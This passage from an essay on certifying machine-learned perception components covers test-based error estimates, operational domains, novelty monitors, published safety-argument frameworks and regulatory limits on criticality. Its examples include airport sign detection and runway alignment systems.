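Engineers can estimate e by testing. If the model made no errors on about 30,000 independent test inputs, they could be 95% confident that its error rate inside the domain is at most 0.01%. But all of those inputs came from inside the domain, so the result is equally likely whether 0.1% or 5% of the inputs in operation lie outside it. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how many outside inputs the monitor detects or how often the model is wrong on those the monitor misses.

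The uncertainty in the error rate can be very large. Suppose an engineer thinks it plausible that 0.1% to 5% of inputs fall outside the domain, that 50% to 99% of those are detected, and that the model gets 10% to 100% of the undetected ones wrong. The error rate is then 1 per 10,000 inputs in the best case and 251 in the worst, and the test results are consistent with both.

A cautious engineer could assume that the monitor detects nothing and that the model is wrong on every input outside the domain. P is then at most e + q, which leaves only q to estimate. To claim at most 3.5 errors in 10,000, the engineer has to show that at most 2.5 inputs in 10,000 lie outside the domain. That takes about 12,000 independent inputs from operation, all of them inside the domain, and a reliable way to tell whether each one is inside, which is hard for photographs.

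Developers can also test a monitor on unfamiliar inputs they have collected. The National Academies describe training a novelty detector on growing numbers of known novelties, testing it on others, and extrapolating the trend to estimate its error rate. For a detector that checks whether the system has left its operational domain, they suggest "surrounding" the domain with examples of departures. Both methods assume that the collected examples represent what the system will encounter later, and they conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

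### From a flight target to a single image

Aviation regulators limit failures per flight or per flight hour, not per image. At 10 images a second, 3.5 errors per 10,000 images would mean about 13 wrong outputs an hour. Most might be harmless because the output for the next image corrects them, so engineers have to work out what error rate per image the system can tolerate.

Ganesh Pai does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. His fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allows the learned component to miss a sign on four flights in 10,000. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the component may miss two signs in every 10,000.

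The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the component would fail about 0.5 times in 10,000, well within the target. It would still meet the target if the network missed the sign in up to 12.4% of images. From these figures, Pai calculates that a test needs at least 26,393 independent images.

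Images of the same sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. The component then fails on at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target of two in 10,000, although the faded signs raise the miss rate per image by less than 0.1 percentage points. Pai uses independence only to set the requirements, and says engineers must verify the component on realistic sequences. They could also test whole encounters. About 15,000 independent encounters without a failure would support the target with 95% confidence.

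Pai's figures also depend on the domain. He assumes that the camera works properly and that nothing in the scene resembles a "No Entry" sign. The error rate stays constant only while the mix of inputs does, so the argument needs a validated ODD and a system that keeps unsuitable inputs away from the component. Pai makes this a requirement on the pre-processing and the architecture but offers no evidence that any system meets it.

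### Where published arguments put the domain

Other methods for building a safety argument also have to include this assumption. One of the best known is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying the model, with a template argument for each. The main claim of the resulting safety argument is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment.

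The description of that environment is part of the context that the AMLAS argument assumes. A later claim that the data are sufficient connects the environment to the model. To support it, developers justify their requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and check the data against them. The deployment stage adds integration tests and ways to handle wrong inputs and outputs. These steps make omissions easier for an assessor to find, but if nobody thought of murals when describing the environment, the data can meet every requirement without containing any.

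Burton starts from the contract described earlier, with its assumptions A about the inputs, and combines four kinds of evidence:

- the measured failure rate;
- tests for particular weaknesses, such as errors that occur in long runs;
- the share of errors that safeguards catch during operation;
- changes to the design or the training data when the other evidence falls short.

Burton wants engineers to measure separately how well the safeguards work for each kind of error. A monitor with an overall detection rate of 95% could catch every blurred image but no missed pedestrians. He calls the remaining step from the evidence to the safety claim a "leap of faith", which engineers should make as small as possible.

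Burton's contract, however, covers only inputs that meet A, so it does not cover the second half of the sum above. He states that engineers also need to argue that the assumptions are valid and remain so in operation, but he does not make that argument. His safeguards include out-of-distribution detection, but he would still need to know how often it works on inputs that violate A.

A fourth approach goes furthest in admitting that the domain has no clear edge. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, study a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centreline after touchdown. The engineers, from GE companies, did the work for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), although it is not FAA policy. They argue for three "Overarching Properties":

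- Intent: the specified behaviour is what people want.
- Correctness: the implementation follows the specification under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the implementation beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because engineers cannot trace its parts to particular requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore require engineers to identify every way the component can fail and to mitigate each one in the component or downstream. An input filter is supposed to remove images unlike the training data. But Paul and colleagues expect the foreseeable conditions to be unbounded in practice, so the network may still get an ordinary image wrong because it never trained on anything similar. Other parts of the aircraft must then handle the error.

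| Approach | Claim that carries the domain assumption | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The environment description is right, and the data are sufficient for it | Justified data requirements, data checks, integration tests |
| Burton | Inputs in operation meet the assumptions A | Left to a separate argument |
| *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* | The component receives only suitable inputs | A requirement on the ODD, pre-processing and architecture |
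| Paul and colleagues | Engineers have identified and mitigated every failure condition | A safety assessment, plus evidence that each project has to supply |

The claim in the last row is very strong. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that, for real-world systems, it is hard to prove that anyone has found all the failure conditions. Their argument is still useful because it gives engineers a reason to look for protection outside the network, where they can test it by ordinary means.

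### Safeguards outside the network

The most direct protection is to use the system in fewer places. Waymo did this when it took its vehicles off freeways. Restricting use reduces q if unfamiliar inputs occur in the excluded places, but it only addresses conditions that someone has recognised as a problem. Burton also suggests changing the vehicle's behaviour, for example by driving more slowly in some weather, so that the same error does less harm.

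An independent safeguard can act on wrong outputs whether the input is inside or outside the domain. Suppose radar-based braking prevents harm from 99% of the wrong outputs inside the domain but only half of those outside. In the example above, the errors that get through fall from 3.5 to 1.3 per 10,000, and 99% of the remaining errors come from inputs outside the domain. Engineers who had tested the braking only inside the domain would expect a hundredfold reduction but get less than a threefold one.

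Redundant copies help less if they share a weakness. Paul and colleagues' aircraft has three cameras, each with its own filter and network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. As written, the rule doesn't cover a case where two or all three networks give the same wrong position. The training images for the network came from one simulated runway, so the half-removed markings of an old centreline at another airport might mislead all three. Many large airports have a radio beam that marks the centreline, which would be a more independent check.

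In the same system, the aircraft loses its steering information if the filters reject the images from all three cameras. Paul and colleagues classify both this loss and wrong steering information as catastrophic. A stricter filter could therefore make wrong information less likely but loss of information more likely.

### Learning from operation

Once a system is in use, engineers can begin to measure quantities they previously had to assume. Besides counting alarms, they have to label a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm, because the alarm log does not include unfamiliar inputs that the monitor missed. In the example, 10,000 such inputs would contain about five from outside the domain, and the model would be wrong on two or three of them. A useful estimate would take hundreds of thousands of labels, and it would apply only to the places and seasons in the sample.

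Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose updating the safety argument while the system runs. For their self-parking car, they build a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) that connects conditions such as fog and light to confidence in the pedestrian detector. The network also includes uncertainty about the training data, the detector's robustness and the thoroughness of the tests. As the car's sensors report new conditions, the software recalculates that confidence and the uncertainty around it.

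This is more informative than a fixed safety case, which gives the same confidence at noon and at dusk. But the links in the Bayesian network still need probabilities from data or experts, and a condition the designers left out, such as dirt on the lens, cannot change the result.

### Limits on criticality

Regulators can also keep learned components out of functions where an error would be disastrous. Aircraft engineers give each function a development assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure. The levels are A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more rigorous development.

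The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 covers nothing above level C. According to the August 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, engineers must carry out a hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for a higher level. The presentation describes the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The warning system for "No Entry" signs would fall within the limit because Pai rates its failure as minor. Paul and colleagues deliberately chose level A for the runway system in their research, so an aircraft maker could not use the first issue of the standard for that system.

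Stopping at level C makes sense given what operating data can establish. For large airliners, the usual limits are about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours and one catastrophic failure per billion. By the same calculation as for test inputs, showing that the first limit is met would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each could collect in one year. The second would take 3 billion hours, or 10,000 years for the same fleet.

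EASA's levels of AI run from 0 to 3 and, as EASA describes them, depend on the role of the human user. They range from software that only processes information to automation with little or no human intervention. Paul and colleagues rated failure of their runway system as catastrophic both with a pilot who can override it and without one. The extension of the concept paper to Level 3 therefore does not by itself mean that learned components may perform the most critical functions.

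EASA reports that certification projects already apply the guidance in its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for technology that the existing rules don't cover. General rules will take longer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to the comments in September.

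A limit on criticality reduces the harm if engineers have estimated q or the detection rate badly, but it doesn't make either value better known. That reduction depends on the severity rating staying correct. Pai can rate a missing alert as minor because the pilots are supposed to look for the signs themselves. If they come to rely on the alert and look less carefully, the same failure becomes more dangerous without any change to the software.

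### Why retraining reopens the argument

The National Academies consider retraining essential for systems in open worlds, where they keep encountering new things. They call for an "outer loop" in which developers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the model. Developers may also have to change how the rest of the system responds. However, retraining can alter every parameter, so the region of acceptable error can shrink in one place as it grows in another.

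Paul and colleagues' report contains a good example, although they present it for a different purpose. It compares small networks that estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from simulated images. Some trained on images from one condition, and one trained on all four conditions. The figures are average squared errors on test images, added up over the two outputs, so lower is better:

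| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues point out that the network trained on everything generalises much better. Its error at night is a fifth of the other network's, but its error in overcast weather is more than twice as high. If the system can tolerate an average error of 20, the additional training brings night into the domain. If it can tolerate only 2, the training removes overcast weather, the only condition in which the other network's error was low enough.

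After retraining, engineers can usually keep the hazard analysis and the ODD. They have to measure the error rate again, and any proof about the old parameters no longer applies. Monitors that read the network's internal values need new limits, and monitors that compare inputs with the training data need the new data. The old test set is useful for finding conditions in which the model now performs worse, but developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will gradually fit it to that set. Paul and colleagues therefore want separate data for development and for final qualification.

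All of this takes time, so developers have a reason to correct known errors outside the network where they can, as with the safety nets for VerticalCAS. The network then stays the same, so the earlier evidence about it still applies. But retraining may be the only way to get a camera-based model to recognize a new kind of vehicle.

### A workable discipline or an unproved model

Supporters of the current approach can point to how aviation has introduced other technologies. The FAA's guiding principles for AI safety (2024) include using existing regulation as far as possible, working incrementally and learning from experience. If learned components start in functions where failures do limited harm, operators can collect evidence before anyone proposes a more critical use.

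They can also argue that regulators have never asked for proof of how ordinary software behaves. Pai explains that the existing guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Instead, developers follow a process that is supposed to find and correct mistakes, and the process is stricter when the consequences of failure are worse. By this standard, certifying the process for a learned component would follow existing practice.

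The comparison is weaker than it looks because the process for ordinary software produces code that people can read and trace to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that the detailed design of a learned model does not trace directly to functional needs. A reviewer who finds that a program ignores negative altitudes can point to the faulty line, but no reviewer can find the missing murals by reading a network's parameters. The same care in development therefore provides less assurance about a learned model.

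The National Academies are more critical. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They want developers to redesign the components to maintain a verified accuracy throughout the operational domain. An FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reviews work from 2021 to 2024 and also finds that using AI safely in these systems will require significant advances in assurance and certification. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring.

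As critics point out, a certificate for a well-run process does not prove how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. This objection is weaker for a warning system that backs up two attentive pilots than for a network that steers an aircraft alone. Engineers could claim, for example, that the warning system is acceptably safe as long as no more than 2.5 inputs in 10,000 lie outside the assumed domain. They could then measure that rate in operation and withdraw the system if it exceeded that limit. With the network that steers alone, an accident might be the first evidence that the assumed rate was wrong.
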